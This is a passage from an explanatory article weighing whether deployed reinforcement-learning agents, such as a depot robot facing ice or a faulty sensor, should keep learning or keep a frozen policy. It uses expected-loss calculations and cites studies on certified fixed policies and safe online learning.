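When the context changed after half of all episodes, collision rates fell from 19.12 to 0.95 percent with one learning algorithm and from 16.56 to 0.20 percent with another. The system also reduced collisions on three road layouts it had not trained on, by between 87 and 97 percent. (The lower end of that range allows for a likely mix-up in the published table, where the averages for the new motorway layout are exactly those of the detailed merging results.)

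All the tests were in simulation, with three runs per setting on the merging task. The context stayed fixed within each episode and followed a pattern the system could learn. The tests included noisy observations but no sensor that was consistently wrong, which could shift every estimate in the same direction.

### What each mistake costs

Since the robot can't be certain what it is facing, its choice should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the yard has really changed and gives a sensor fault the other 10 percent. Failing to adapt to a real change costs 10, in late deliveries. Learning from a fault costs 200, because the robot may speed up and hit something. The expected losses are

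$$\text{adapt: } 0.1 \times 200 = 20, \qquad \text{wait: } 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

The robot should wait, even though it is probably right about the ice. Adapting is better only when the odds of a real change exceed 200 to 10, a probability of about 95.2 percent.

The odds are currently 9 to 1 in favor of ice over a fault, so one moderately informative test could be enough to decide whether the robot should adapt. Suppose a short test drive identifies either cause correctly five times out of six. A result that points to ice raises the odds to 45 to 1, and the robot should adapt. A result that points to a fault lowers them to 1.8 to 1, and the robot should wait. If the robot follows the test, it wrongly learns from a fault with probability 0.017 and wrongly waits with probability 0.15. The expected loss is 3.3 + 1.5 = 4.8, compared with 9 without the test, so the test is worth running if it adds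 a loss of less than about 4.2.

A third option is to park the robot or hand it to a human driver. If the loss from doing this is 5 whatever the cause, the choices are as follows.

| Belief that the change is real | Adapt | Wait | Use the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| 95.2% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 5 |
| 97.8%, after a test that points to ice | 4.3 | 9.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 9.9 | 5 |

When the fallback is available, the robot should adapt only above 97.5 percent. For a similar reason, Nguyen and Huynh's method for weak motors abstains when its lower bound on performance is too low.

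Waiting is sensible only for a limited time. If the loss of 10 recurs every day while the 200 is a single accident, waiting three days has an expected loss of 27, compared with 20 for adapting at once. More ordinary readings may not help, so while it waits the robot should run a test that distinguishes ice from a sensor fault, or call an engineer. Many automatic triggers in current detectors start training whenever a statistic crosses a threshold, without this calculation.

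Designers can also reduce the harm from a mistake. Suppose the robot trains a copy of its policy while a cautious controller drives, and engineers check the copy before it takes over. If this cuts the loss from learning from a fault to 40, the expected loss from adapting at the same 90 percent belief is only 4, so the robot can start learning.

### Learning in deployment or a frozen policy?

Researchers disagree about whether agents should keep learning after deployment. Behdin and colleagues argue that they should, as long as they still receive a trustworthy reward signal and lack the resources to reach the best policy. A fixed policy gets worse as machines age, users change their habits and new situations arise, and each decline continues until engineers notice it and retrain the policy. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusted, a fixed policy failed, while one that kept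 learning coped.

They also point to commercial systems. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers train and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The developers reported 21 percent fewer suggestions and a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Lyft let an algorithm that matches drivers with passengers learn from each outcome, and reported millions of additional rides and more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

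Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing a policy does not make it safe. Even when an industrial arm repeats one movement, its joints wear and its accuracy drifts, so a policy that passed every test when the arm was new can become unsafe without any change to its code. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

In their commercial examples, mistakes do little harm. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion, and a poor match wastes a few minutes. If failing to adapt does 10 times as much harm as learning from a bad signal, the agent should adapt whenever it thinks a real change is more than about 9 percent likely. The results don't isolate the benefit of continual learning, since a single round of training on the same feedback might have produced much of the gain at Cursor.

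The case for frozen policies is strongest where a mistake could injure someone. Engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively and list the ways it fails, but once the weights change, those results describe a policy that is no longer running. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses this advantage of fixed policies in industrial processes. It tests a trained policy under a specified range of stresses, concentrating on the conditions where uncertainty most affects the decision, and then approves the policy, hands over to a conventional controller, or rejects the policy. Approving a bad policy can cause safety violations, while declining a good one loses only the difference in performance between it and the conventional controller.

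A fixed policy can still respond to its surroundings. *Certify, Then Select* (2026) has a robot's fixed policy generate several short action sequences, discards those that fail a safety check, and picks the most promising of the rest. Its main limitation is that "selection cannot create behaviour the policy never samples". If the depot robot learned only on dry ground, its policy may never generate braking gentle enough for ice, so every sequence would fail the check and the robot would use its backup all winter.

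The backup has to be safe in the new conditions too. An emergency stop that works on dry ground can make a robot slide on ice. The safety result in *Certify, Then Select* also doesn't cover hazards that reach a stationary robot, such as a lorry reversing towards the parked depot robot.

On the first icy morning, freezing the depot robot's policy is easier to justify than letting it learn, because the cause is uncertain and a collision would be serious. The case for freezing weakens as the winter goes on. Once engineers have checked the speed sensor and confirmed the ice, the signal meets the condition that Behdin and colleagues set, and each further day without learning means fewer deliveries for little gain in safety.

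Some systems try to learn within fixed boundaries. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends a learning policy with a safe one prepared in advance, giving the safe policy more influence where the risk is higher. On a real cart balancing a pole, the learner improved while it operated and gradually relied less on the safe policy. The designers worked out beforehand the region from which the cart could always recover. The method can adjust that region when obstacles move, but a worn motor is a different problem because it may leave the cart unable to recover from positions that were safe before.
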